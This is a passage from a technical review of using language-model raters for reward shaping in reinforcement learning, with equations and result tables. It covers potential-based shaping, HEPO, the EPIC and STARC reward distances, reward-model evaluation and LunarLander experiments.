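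The best possible potential sets $\Phi(s)$ to the highest expected return obtainable from state $s$. Klassen notes that this makes learning easy, because the value of every state in the shaped task is then zero and the benefit of a good action appears in the immediate reward. To provide this potential, a rater has to judge long-term prospects. It is unclear whether language models can do this, given the near-zero rank correlations with the critic's estimate in *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents*.

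### Score differences as the whole reward

An early attempt to use changes in a language model's scores was Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*. They sampled pairs of consecutive states and asked a language model whether the transition between them was a good one. They then fitted a small model that gives every state a score $\sigma(s)$, using the Bradley-Terry formula, and paid the agent

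$$r_t = \sigma(s_t) - \sigma(s_{t-1}).$$

Three of the tasks were grid puzzles where an agent had to reach a goal past zero, one or two locked doors. The researchers could compute the correct order of states for these puzzles. The table shows the accuracy of the language model's rankings on 1,000 pairs, and then that of the small model trained on such rankings.

| Task | Llama 3 8B | Mixtral | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4 |
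|---|---|---|---|---|
| No locked door | 0.69, 0.77 | 0.76, 0.89 | 0.93, 0.98 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| One locked door | 0.54, 0.55 | 0.65, 0.74 | 0.89, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.98 |
| Two locked doors | 0.58, 0.66 | 0.60, 0.66 | 0.90, 0.96 | 0.99, 0.99 |

These language models are long out of date, but the idea behind the method does not depend on them. When a rater contradicts itself about two states, the small model gives them nearly equal scores, and the reward for moving between them is close to zero. To see why, suppose the rater prefers state $a$ to state $b$ in a share $c$ of repeated calls. The small model's predicted probability of that preference is $p = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, where $\Delta = \sigma(a) - \sigma(b)$. Training minimises

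$$-c\ln p - (1-c)\ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = c$. Taken on its own, the pair therefore ends up with a difference of

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

An evenly split rater produces a difference of 0, a 60% majority produces 0.41, and a 90% majority 2.20. The agent therefore gets little reward where the rater is unsure, which is better than a large reward in a random direction. But the formula measures only how consistent the rater is, so a rater that makes the same mistake in 90% of its calls produces a difference of 2.20 in the wrong direction.

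With one call per pair to either of the two better language models, agents trained on score differences learned the grid puzzles faster than agents rewarded with the scores themselves. With Mixtral or Llama 3 8B, every method failed on both puzzles with locked doors. In three simulated control tasks, the methods mostly performed similarly. On Hopper, in which a one-legged robot learns to move forward, the scores themselves worked better than their differences when they came from the two weaker models. Lin and colleagues suspect that their prompt caused this result, because it asked about the robot's speed and led these models to favour moving faster rather than simply moving forward.

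Calling the language model several times per pair recovered some of the losses. In a simulation of the puzzle with two locked doors, the researchers added random errors to correct rankings until only 60% were right. Agents trained on one such ranking per pair earned a return of about 0, while agents trained on ten came close to the optimal return. The simulation assumes that errors are independent, but a real rater often repeats its mistakes. A more modest test with real rankings used five calls per pair to Mixtral. Agents learned faster and earned higher returns than with one call in every task tried, with the largest gain in the puzzle with one locked door.

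The 1999 guarantee does not apply to this method, because the score difference is the main reward and there is no task reward to preserve. If Lin and colleagues had met all the conditions, with a discount in the formula and a final score of zero, every policy would have had the same return and the agent would have had nothing to learn. Without discounting, the rewards add up to $\sigma(s_T) - \sigma(s_0)$, so the agent learns to reach a final state with a high score, whether or not the score is right. This total does not depend on the number of steps, so the agent has no reason to finish quickly. That may explain why the researchers found a penalty for each step essential in most tasks, although their method was much less sensitive to the size of the penalty than using the scores directly as rewards.

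### Later work with a task reward

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, make the same criticism of Lin and colleagues and restore the missing part. Their agents control a simulated robot arm and earn 1 point for every step in which an object is where it should be. A small vision-language model compares pairs of camera images, and a reward model learns a score from its choices. Müller and Kudenko add the change in that score to the task reward. They cap the score at 0.9, below the 1 point for success, so that reaching the goal always brings a positive reward. Because the score changes as new labels arrive, they recompute the stored rewards after each update. According to earlier work they cite, the guarantee still holds when a potential changes over time.

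They compared this with adding the learned score itself to the same task reward:

| Task | Accuracy of the labels | Adding the score | Adding the change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 75% | Helped | Helped |
| Top burner | 70% | Interfered with learning | Helped |
| Light switch | 60% | Interfered with learning | Helped |
| Button press | 59% | Interfered with learning | Helped |
| Window | 55% | Helped | Helped |
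| Door | 49% | Worse than no rater | Helped slightly |
| Drawer | 48% | Worse than no rater | Helped slightly |

Always preferring the image in the same position would be right 49.5% of the time, so the labels for the last two tasks contained almost no information. Adding the score helped at 55% label accuracy and did harm at 70%, so label accuracy was a poor guide to whether adding the score was safe. Adding the change in score did no harm in any of these seven tasks.

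Müller and Kudenko then replaced the vision-language model with computed labels of known accuracy and trained 20 agents at each accuracy level on the door task. The labels began to speed up learning at about 60% accuracy. When every label was wrong, the agents started slowly but still learned the task, and eventually did better than agents without shaping. The researchers suggest that the misleading rewards at least made the agents explore more. In a task where success is harder to reach by chance, a bad potential could keep an agent away from the goal throughout training.

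A language model can also write the potential as code. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o divide robot tasks into subtasks and write a function that measures overall progress. Agents learned reliably when they received the discounted change in progress, plus a bonus for success. When they received the progress value itself at every step, their reward kept rising while their success rate first rose and then fell. Both versions used the same function, so the difference came from how its output was turned into reward.

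The standard algorithm Q-learning keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state. Zhang and colleagues also include a proof, following work by Wiewiora, that adding potential-based rewards to Q-learning has the same effect as adding $\Phi(s)$ to the initial estimates. The rater's score therefore acts as a first guess that experience corrects, which helps explain why a bad potential is relatively harmless.

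The conditions can still fail in a subtle way. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, combine shaping with a language model that plans a series of subgoals. A second prompt scores how close the agent is to the current subgoal $g$, and the agent earns

$$\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}, g_t) - \Phi(s_t, g_t).$$

The paper presents a proof that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but the scores cancel from one step to the next only while the subgoal stays the same. Suppose a robot has just picked up a key. Its new state scores 1 for the subgoal "pick up the key" but 0.1 for the next subgoal, "go to the door". The reward for picking up the key added the 1, and the next step's reward subtracts only the 0.1, so the robot keeps a bonus of about 0.9. Such bonuses could reward needless detours, and in the paper's test of the planner, the average plan contained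 5.3 subgoals that matched nothing in the reference plan. Scoring the new state against the new subgoal, $\Phi(s_{t+1}, g_{t+1})$, would make the terms cancel again.

Hounwanou and colleagues checked their result in a three-state task with four sets of scores, one of them deliberately bad and many times larger than the reward. The best policy stayed the same each time, but its value could change. With a score of 1 in every state, it went from 0.9 to 0.71, as the telescoping formula predicts ($0.9 + 0.9^2 - 1$). The $0.9^2$ term appears because the final potential was not zero. This did not affect the best policy here, but a final potential of −3 in the same task would have made it better never to finish. The check did not measure learning speed, and the researchers switched shaping off in their training run because two calls to the language model per step would have taken weeks.

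### Two small raters and a simulated driver

Direct addition remains common because it is simple and needs only a score for each step. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared adding, averaging and centring for an agent that drives on a simulated highway. The agent can change lanes in either direction, speed up, slow down or do nothing. It observes its own speed and, for the left, current and right lanes, the *time to collision*, which is how long it would take to hit the vehicle ahead if neither vehicle changed speed. The simulator's reward favours speed and penalises collisions.

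During training, a language model scored each step from 0 to 10. The prompt gave the action, the car's speed, and the time to collision in the current lane before and after the action. The scoring instructions put avoiding collisions first, then a speed of about 30 metres per second if safe, and smooth, human-like driving. The language models were Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, both small enough to run on a single graphics card. The agent did not need them to drive after training.

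Anvar and colleagues trained agents for 20,000 or 50,000 steps in highway-fast, a simplified version of the highway. They tested each agent for 100 episodes there, on the full highway, and on a road with merging traffic. The table shows the percentage of episodes without a collision and, in brackets, a speed score from 0 (20 metres per second or less) to 1 (30 or more).

| Test, training steps | No rater | Qwen3, added | Qwen3, averaged | Qwen3, centred | Gemma3, added | Gemma3, averaged | Gemma3, centred |
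|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 20,000 | 63 (0.83) | 92 (0.57) | 73 (0.77) | 96 (0.50) | 95 (0.23) | 100 (0.35) | 94 (0.48) |
| Highway, 50,000 | 89 (0.68) | 91 (0.32) | 57 (0.78) | 80 (0.70) | 95 (0.23) | 99 (0.26) | 97 (0.22) |
| Highway-fast, 20,000 | 64 (0.74) | 96 (0.43) | 60 (0.71) | 87 (0.45) | 93 (0.23) | 98 (0.26) | 91 (0.42) |
| Highway-fast, 50,000 | 79 (0.64) | 89 (0.26) | 57 (0.73) | 79 (0.60) | 91 (0.22) | 96 (0.21) | 96 (0.20) |
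| Merging, 20,000 | 62 (0.77) | 67 (0.68) | 46 (0.81) | 72 (0.55) | 93 (0.23) | 91 (0.34) | 84 (0.44) |
| Merging, 50,000 | 73 (0.74) | 90 (0.30) | 54 (0.79) | 74 (0.73) | 91 (0.39) | 98 (0.34) | 97 (0.37) |

The raters' effects differ most with equal averaging. On the highway after 50,000 steps, the agent trained with Gemma3 avoided collisions in 99% of episodes, compared with 57% for the agent trained with Qwen3 and 89% for the one trained without a rater. The Gemma3 agent also drove more slowly, at about 22.6 metres per second, compared with 27.8 for the Qwen3 agent and 26.8 for the one without a rater. It changed lanes 1.15 times per episode, compared with 7.83 for the Qwen3 agent and 4.47 without a rater.

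Anvar and colleagues attribute some of the variation to the three formulas, but the formulas as printed are almost the same. They added the scores with $\lambda = 1$, which is exactly twice the average. After centring, they rescaled the total from its range of −0.5 to 1.5 back to a range of 0 to 1. If that means adding 0.5 and dividing by 2, the result is

$$\frac{r_t + (q_t - 0.5) + 0.5}{2} = 0.5\,r_t + 0.5\,q_t,$$

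so the rescaling undoes the centring and gives the average again. The 57% and 80% for Qwen3 on the highway would then come from two agents with the same reward. The likeliest reason for the gap is chance in training, since the table has only one result for each combination. Testing for 100 episodes makes each percentage fairly precise for one agent, but it can't show how much a second training run would have differed. The three tests are not independent repetitions either, because they used the same agents.

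The caution associated with Gemma3 is less likely to be due to chance. In every test, all agents trained with its scores had fewer collisions and drove much more slowly than the agent without a rater. Gemma3 was also cautious when Anvar and colleagues let the language models drive directly. It avoided collisions in 94% of episodes on highway-fast, with a speed score of 0.05 and no lane changes. In one sample situation, the car was travelling at 25 metres per second with 6 seconds to a collision in its own lane. The prompt allowed the driver to speed up when the time to collision was above 3 seconds, but both models chose to do nothing.

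Part of the caution may come from adding points at every step. If a crash ends the episode, as it does in many driving simulators, a constant bonus makes survival more valuable. Take a fast driver who earns 0.9 per step with a 1% risk of crashing at each step, and a slow driver who earns 0.6 with a risk of 0.2%. With Anvar and colleagues' discount factor of 0.98, and ignoring any penalty for the crash itself, the expected return is

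$$\frac{\text{reward per step}}{1 - 0.98 \times (1 - \text{crash risk})}.$$

| Extra reward per step | Fast driver | Slow driver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.2 | 27.3 |
| 0.7, the same score for both | 53.7 | 59.2 |
| 0.2, the same score after centring | 36.9 | 36.4 |

A rater that gave both drivers a 7 would make slow driving the better policy. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the agents trained on averages with Qwen3 drove fast and collided often.

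The prompt probably also contributed. It described a higher time to collision as safer, and the easiest way to raise that number is to slow down. It also left out the neighbouring lanes, which the agent could observe, so the rater could not tell whether a lane change was better than the alternatives or whether a car that braked had a clear lane beside it. A person given the same text might also have scored cautiously.

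The simulator also makes slow driving look safer than it is. As Anvar and colleagues point out, faster traffic overtakes a slow car and leaves the road around it nearly empty, so the car has little to collide with. On a real highway, driving well below the speed of traffic creates risks. Counting only collisions would have ranked Gemma3's agents first without showing that they had partly stopped doing the task. Larger and newer language models may be less cautious, but the study did not test any.

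### Requiring the agent to do well on the task

Potential-based shaping protects the optimal policy, but no real training run is certain to find it. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, argue that engineers care more about getting a better policy than about preserving an ideal one. Their method, HEPO (Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization), trains two policies side by side. The reference policy $\pi_H$ learns from the heuristic reward alone. The main policy $\pi$ learns from the heuristic and the task reward together, but has to do at least as well on the task as the reference:

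$$\max_{\pi}\,\big[H(\pi) + J(\pi)\big], \qquad \text{with } J(\pi) - J(\pi_H) \geq 0.$$

Here $J$ is the expected return in task reward, such as a point for success, and $H$ is the expected return in heuristic reward. A language model's scores could replace the heuristic reward, although Lee and colleagues did not test that.

HEPO enforces the constraint with an adjustable weight $\alpha$, which cannot fall below 0:

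1. Each policy collects half of the trajectories, and both learn from all of them.
2. The main policy updates as if the reward for each step were $(1+\alpha)$ times the task reward plus the heuristic reward.
3. The algorithm estimates the gap $J(\pi) - J(\pi_H)$.
4. If the main policy is behind, $\alpha$ rises and the task reward counts for more. If it is ahead, $\alpha$ falls.

For example, if the main policy succeeds 40% of the time and the reference succeeds 60% of the time, a step size of 0.5 increases $\alpha$ by 0.1. The designer no longer has to find a fixed weight by trial and error.

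Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on 29 simulated robot tasks with expert-written heuristics. A policy trained with HEPO had a 62% chance of beating one trained on the heuristic alone, a modest but statistically significant advantage. A fixed mixture of the two rewards did slightly worse than the heuristic alone. HEPO's advantage was larger with poor heuristics. Twelve graduate students wrote rewards for a robot arm that opens a cabinet, and two of the rewards had the wrong sign, so they rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. On a scale where the expert reward scores 1, HEPO averaged 0.94 across the twelve rewards and ordinary training on them averaged 0.44. Both averages leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the runs. HEPO was clearly better for nine of the twelve rewards.

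In the same experiments, potential-based shaping did no better than the task reward alone on the 29 tasks and scored close to zero with the students' rewards. But Lee and colleagues used the heuristic reward itself as the potential. A reward for one step, which may include penalties for the action, is a poor estimate of how promising a state is, and it breaks the condition that the potential depends only on the state. The result is a reason not to use just any available number as a potential, but it is weaker evidence against the learned progress scores that Müller and Kudenko used.

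HEPO needs a task reward, so it cannot help where the language model's scores are the only signal, and it is not guaranteed to reach the optimal policy. Its constraint is also weakest when the scores are most misleading. If they mislead the reference policy so badly that it never succeeds, the main policy satisfies the constraint without succeeding either, and the constraint does not push $\alpha$ up. EIPO, an earlier method, avoids this weakness by comparing the main policy with one trained on the task reward alone. In the tests on 29 tasks, however, EIPO did not outperform the heuristic alone, because policies trained only on sparse task rewards performed too poorly to be a demanding baseline.

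## Whether agreement before training predicts what the agent learns

A rater's scores can rank every step in the same order as the heuristic reward and still lead the agent to learn a different policy. Suppose a robot can reach the door by a north path, with a heuristic reward of 1 at each of two steps, or by a south path, with rewards of 0 and then 3. The south path has the higher total, 3 to 2. If the rater gives the last south step 1.5 instead of 3 and scores the other steps the same, that step still ranks first, so the rank correlation over the four steps is 1. But the north path now has the higher total, 2 to 1.5.

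The reverse can happen too, because potential-based shaping changes the rewards of single steps but not the optimal policy. If the halfway point of the south path has a potential of 2 and every other state has 0, the path's first step gains 2 points and its second step loses 2:

| Rewards | North path | South path | Better path | Rank correlation with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 3 = 3 | South | 1 |
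| 3 rescored as 1.5 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 | North | 1 |
| Shaped | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | South | −0.82 |

The problem arises when the scores are added up. If the rater compares everything that happens from one moment to the end of the episode, there are no step scores to add. Yu proves that changing the totals for these stretches without changing their order leaves the learning updates in that paper the same. Scores used as rewards for single steps need a different kind of check.

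### EPIC and STARC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance between two reward functions that doesn't require training an agent. They call it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. Its first stage removes any potential-based shaping by replacing each reward with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

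Here $S$ and $S'$ are random states and $A$ is a random action. If shaping lowers every reward for leaving state $s$ by 2, it also lowers the average reward for leaving $s$ by 2, and subtracting that average cancels the change. The term with $s'$ likewise cancels the change from shaping at the state where the step ends.

The second stage computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions and turns it into a distance:

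$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The EPIC distance is 0 for a perfect correlation, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. According to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), EPIC ignores changes of scale, constant shifts and shaping because none of them changes the optimal policy.

When two rewards differ by a constant at every step, an EPIC distance of 0 guarantees the same optimal behavior only if the task has no end, as Gleave and colleagues assume. If a rater added 0.7 points to every step, its scores would be at distance 0 from the original reward, but the bonus can teach a robot to wander around instead of finishing. Using EPIC on tasks with episodes that can end early therefore requires a separate check for constant bonuses.

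EPIC also comes with a guarantee. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are optimal policies for rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, and $G_A$ is the expected return under $R_A$, then

$$G_A(\pi_A) - G_A(\pi_B) \leq \frac{16K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D.$$

$K$ is at least 1 and grows if the sample covers the transitions of the two optimal policies poorly. The bound is loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards that are all 1 or −1, regret cannot exceed 200, but even with $K = 1$, the bound falls below 200 only when $D$ is under 0.125, which requires a correlation above about 0.97.

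The distance was more informative in practice than the bound suggests. Gleave and colleagues tested it on PointMaze, where an agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. They measured each reward's distance from the true reward on transitions from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two, then trained agents on each reward.

| Reward | Distance × 1,000, random | Distance × 1,000, expert | Distance × 1,000, mixture | True return after training |
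|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.6 |
| Inferred from demonstrations (states only) | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 |
| Inferred from demonstrations (states and actions) | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 |

The researchers designed Mirage to make the measure fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except at a distant spot across the wall from the agent, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Random agents rarely reach that spot and experts almost never do, so on either sample Mirage looks better than any of the learned rewards. But agents trained on it did about as badly as those trained on the worst reward in the table. Only the sample that mixed expert and random actions revealed the flaw, because the expert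 actions took the agent around the wall and the random ones made it stray from the goal.

EPIC is awkward to use with a language model. The random draws in the formula produce transitions that may be physically impossible, such as a robot jumping across the room in one step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises EPIC for this, because a learned reward can be inaccurate on transitions unlike those in its training data. A language model's scores for such transitions probably mean little as well. The formula also needs about 200,000 scores for a sample of 1,000 transitions, if each of the two averages that depend on the transition uses 100 draws.

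Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, proposed a family of distances that avoids the impossible transitions and has a stronger guarantee. One version replaces each reward with

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^{\pi}(S') - V^{\pi}(s)\big],$$

where $S'$ is now a state that really can follow, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ under some fixed policy, such as a random one. The result is how much better action $a$ is than that policy's average choice in $s$. The method then scales both sets of numbers to the same overall size and measures the distance between them.

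In the example with two paths, a robot that chooses at random expects 2.5 points under the original rewards. Relative to that average, going south is worth +0.5 and going north −0.5. The shaped rewards give the same two values, so their distance from the original is 0. If the 3 is rescored as 1.5, going south is worth −0.25 and going north +0.25. After scaling, these values are the exact opposite of the original ones, so the distance is the largest possible. STARC therefore correctly handles both cases that the rank correlation gets wrong.

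The distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. If a proxy prefers one policy to another, the true return lost by following that preference is at most a constant times the distance, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. For some pair of policies, the loss is also at least another constant times the distance. EPIC has neither property. Its upper limit on the loss depends on the size of the rewards instead of on what a policy can gain, and it can give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies the same way. The theorems prove that the constants exist, but not that they are small enough to be useful in a particular task.

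Skalse and colleagues compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.856 for this version of STARC and 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates from samples can be far off, though. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimates still put the rewards in the right order, with 1.26 for a reward with a second, false target and 1.38 for a random one.

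Both measures need a trusted reward for comparison, and a heuristic reward has omissions of its own. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that uses pairs of good and bad trajectories instead. The check trains a policy to imitate the bad trajectories, then improves it in small steps towards the good ones, which yields a series of policies in a known order. It then ranks the policies by their total candidate reward over new trajectories and compares this ranking with the known order using Spearman's rho. Because it uses totals, it would catch the rescored 3. It assumes that the good trajectories come from an optimal expert, and it requires a score for every step. Five policies with 20 trajectories each, at 100 steps per trajectory, would need 10,000 scores for each starting state.

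### Evidence from training language models

Most tests of whether agreement predicts training results come from chatbots. A chatbot's answer usually gets one score for the whole text, so the problem of adding up scores across steps does not arise. Even so, agreement does not reliably predict the results of training.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of deliberately wrong labels. Each model served in turn as the "true" reward, with the other nine as proxies. They measured how often a proxy ordered pairs of answers correctly, and how much of the possible gain in true reward a chatbot achieved when optimised for that proxy. The Spearman correlation between these two measures was 0.75 when the chatbot kept the highest-scored of several answers, and 0.61 when it was trained with PPO, a common reinforcement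 learning algorithm.

Wen and colleagues call this relationship weak, which seems too harsh for correlations of that size. The bigger problem is that proxies of similar accuracy led to quite different results. In the simplest theory, a proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the noise has the same variance as the true reward, the proxy orders 75% of pairs correctly, and each extra point of score corresponds to half a point of true reward on average. Some of the real proxies behaved roughly like this, but with others of similar accuracy, the true reward fell as optimisation continued.

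Measuring agreement with five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO from 0.64 to between 0.66 and 0.69, depending on the measure, which is within the margin of error. The quality of the answers in the test mattered more. The most predictive pairs for PPO compared a high-ranking answer with a middling one, while those for picking the best of several answers compared a middling answer with a poor one. Stronger optimisation evidently makes the top of the ranking more important. One limitation is that all ten reward models started from the same language model and differed only in their training labels, so they may share errors that a person would notice.

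In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used nine well-known reward models to choose between answers from Llama 3.1 8B, and trained a separate copy of the model on each set of choices. They then put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. After 12,190 votes, the best copy had a rating of 1216, compared with 1178 for the original model. Four of the nine copies were rated slightly below the original.

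Of the 12 measures that Frick and colleagues computed beforehand, plain pairwise accuracy on human preferences predicted the ratings best, with a correlation of about 0.77. Because the study included only nine reward models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. Accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories predicted the ratings better than its average accuracy did, perhaps because a chatbot in training can exploit any weak area.

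Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau had almost no relation to the ratings, but this is not a reason to avoid them for rating actions. Frick and colleagues computed them on overall rankings of 20 chatbots, which leave out most of the information about individual answers. A rank correlation computed within each state is closer to their pairwise accuracy.

The two studies seem to disagree about RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Accuracy on it went with better results in Wen and colleagues' experiment and with worse ones among Frick and colleagues' nine. The likely reason is that Wen and colleagues' models ranged from good to deliberately spoiled, while Frick and colleagues picked models that already did well on the test. A benchmark can separate good raters from bad ones and still be useless for choosing among the good ones. (All these models are now old, so their individual scores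 no longer matter much.)

### When accurate scores teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason why accuracy is not enough. A learning algorithm needs differences between the rewards for things the agent actually does. Suppose two raters have perfect accuracy, meaning that both order four landings correctly. The first scores the landings 2, 4, 6 and 8, while the second scores them 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 and 9.9. If the agent achieves the best landing only once in ten thousand attempts, it gets almost the same score from the second rater on nearly every attempt.

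Razin and colleagues measure this with the *reward variance*, the variance of the reward over the answers that the current policy gives to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3},$$

so a hundredfold drop in variance makes this minimum about 4.6 times longer.

To test this, they trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, on several reward models, with another reward model as the true reward. Four of the signals were:

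| Reward signal | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on other models' answers | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect order, small differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The reward signal that ranked answers perfectly but gave them similar scores raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate signals did. Early in training, using one of the inaccurate reward models worked better than using the true reward itself. Across six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the scores and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Multiplying all the scores by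 ten would not have helped, because the researchers had already put the reward models on a common scale.

The advantage of high variance is temporary. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the inaccurate models and could fall. In a second experiment, training with the highest-variance public reward model raised that model's score the most, but the true reward did not rise accordingly because the model was inaccurate. Variance matters when an agent has to learn from the scores step by step, but accuracy is enough when the scores are only used to select the best of several finished answers.

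Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the rater, so the best rater for one agent can be a poor one for another. Yu's stronger Gemini model gave many lander descriptions a 0, which may be fine for an agent that sometimes lands, but an agent that always crashes could get only zeros.

A chatbot can also improve when its rewards are random or wrong. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with correct, random and deliberately wrong rewards. Its score on the MATH500 test rose from 40.8 to 71.0 with correct rewards, to 57.5 with random ones and to 57.0 with wrong ones. On logic puzzles that it could hardly solve at first, correct rewards raised its score from 1.5 to 42.6, random ones raised it only to 10.2, and wrong ones lowered it to 0. Llama 3.1 8B, which was weaker at mathematics, got worse on MATH500 with random rewards. Wu and colleagues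 conclude that bad rewards help only if the model is already good at the task.

An agent that learns to control a robot or a lander usually starts with no skill, so training it on bad rewards is more likely to fail than training a pretrained model on them. If a pretrained model improves with training, that is weak evidence that the rater's scores are good unless a run with random scores does worse.

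### Landing on the left half of the pad

Yu's experiment with the left half of the landing pad directly tests a check made before training, because Yu wrote down the criteria and predictions in advance. The rater, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, passed the first calibration by choosing the left landing in 98% of pairs with one landing on each side. But that calibration included no pairs of crashes, which make up almost all early comparisons, and all five agents crashed in every episode.

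Yu then added speeds and leg contact to the descriptions, which had lacked them, and ran a new calibration that included pairs of crashes. The rater passed this calibration too, and Yu trained five more agents.

| Training signal | Runs | Landed | Crashed | Finished left, if no crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | 10 | 81% | 5% | 52% |
| True objective as a reward | 10 | 71% | 5% | 67% |
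| Perfect comparisons at every step | 10 | 96% | 2% | 74% |
| Perfect comparisons every 20 steps | 10 | 92% | 2% | 80% |
| Rater, original descriptions | 5 | 0% | 100% | – |
| Rater, better descriptions | 5 | 27% | 30% | 99% |

With better descriptions, the agents learned the requirement in all five runs, but their landing rates varied a lot between runs, and 43% of episodes ended at the time limit. Yu had predicted that at least 85% would land and that 70% to 75% would finish on the left, so even the improved calibration predicted both results poorly. The experiment stopped at five runs because the landing rate was below the 80% Yu required to continue.

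The runs with perfect comparisons every 20 steps used the same algorithm, so the low landing rate comes from the rater's judgements. During training, the rater's comparisons agreed with the perfect ones 60% to 69% of the time. Yu attributes the shortfall mainly to comparisons between crashes of nearly equal severity, where the rater's accuracy was close to chance.

Two other causes may have contributed. Under the prompt, finishing on the right failed the requirement "even if the landing is otherwise good", whereas the true objective only subtracts 80 points for it. The rater may therefore have ranked a lander that ran out of time on the left above one that landed on the right. That would also explain why its agents finished on the left more often than those trained on perfect comparisons. Some of the 43% may also have been standing on the pad with their engines still firing. In the earlier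 test, Yu's raters often failed to rank a completed landing above that outcome, and if the two are ranked equally, an agent gets no extra reward for switching off its engines.

### The same error rate, different results

Yu also tested how much the type of error matters. In ordinary LunarLander, a program replaced the language model and made one of four types of error in about 25% of comparisons. The table shows the average final return over ten runs. The version with a critic also learns, from the same comparisons, which states tend to win. It then subtracts the result expected from the states alone, so that an action gets less credit for a lucky starting position.

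| Errors | Basic method | With a critic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 262 | 258 |
| Independent of the pair | 70 | 259 |
| Concentrated near ties | 258 | 261 |
| Favouring one position | 250 | 263 |
| Choosing the first item when unsure | 249 | 263 |

Independent errors affect obvious comparisons as often as close ones. A clear win should count as +1, but with a 25% error rate it counts on average as

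$$0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times (-1) = 0.5.$$

If a rater with 75% accuracy makes errors equally often on all pairs, the useful signal halves while the random variation stays the same. If it makes errors only on pairs with nearly equal outcomes, clear wins keep almost their full weight and the errors have little effect. Two raters with the same 75% accuracy could therefore train agents with returns of 70 and 258. Accuracy on pairs with a large gap can be used to distinguish these raters, but a single agreement figure cannot.

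The result for the basic method with independent errors varied a lot between runs (70 ± 79), and the critic removed the problem entirely. The critic was less reliable on Acrobot, a task in which a two-part arm must swing itself up. The return with the critic fell from −86 to −142 when the errors favoured one position, and to −177 when the program chose the first item if unsure, because one or two of the ten runs failed. Position bias can therefore make individual runs fail, even though in theory it is harmless on average.

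Errors near ties did no harm in the simulated test, although Yu blames them for the poor landings with a real rater. One difference is that the simulated errors were random, so they cancelled out over many comparisons, while a language model can make the same mistake about two similar crashes every time. The real rater also got only 78% of the clearly different crashes right, and the theory identifies errors on such pairs as harmful. Finally, when almost every pair is a near tie, few clear comparisons are left to learn from. The simulated test therefore supports tolerating random errors in close cases, but not ignoring close cases altogether.

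### What to sample before training

A check before training should use the comparisons that the agent will actually produce, starting with its first clumsy attempts. Running an untrained policy costs almost nothing and would have shown Yu that nearly all the early pairs were crashes. Suppose that 70% of early comparisons are between nearly equal crashes, 25% between clearly different crashes, and 5% between landings on the left and right. With Yu's accuracy figures for the three groups, the rater would be right in

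$$0.70 \times 0.53 + 0.25 \times 0.78 + 0.05 \times 0.98 \approx 0.62$$

of cases. The shares are invented, but the result is within the 60% to 69% that Yu observed during training, and far from the 98% of the first calibration.

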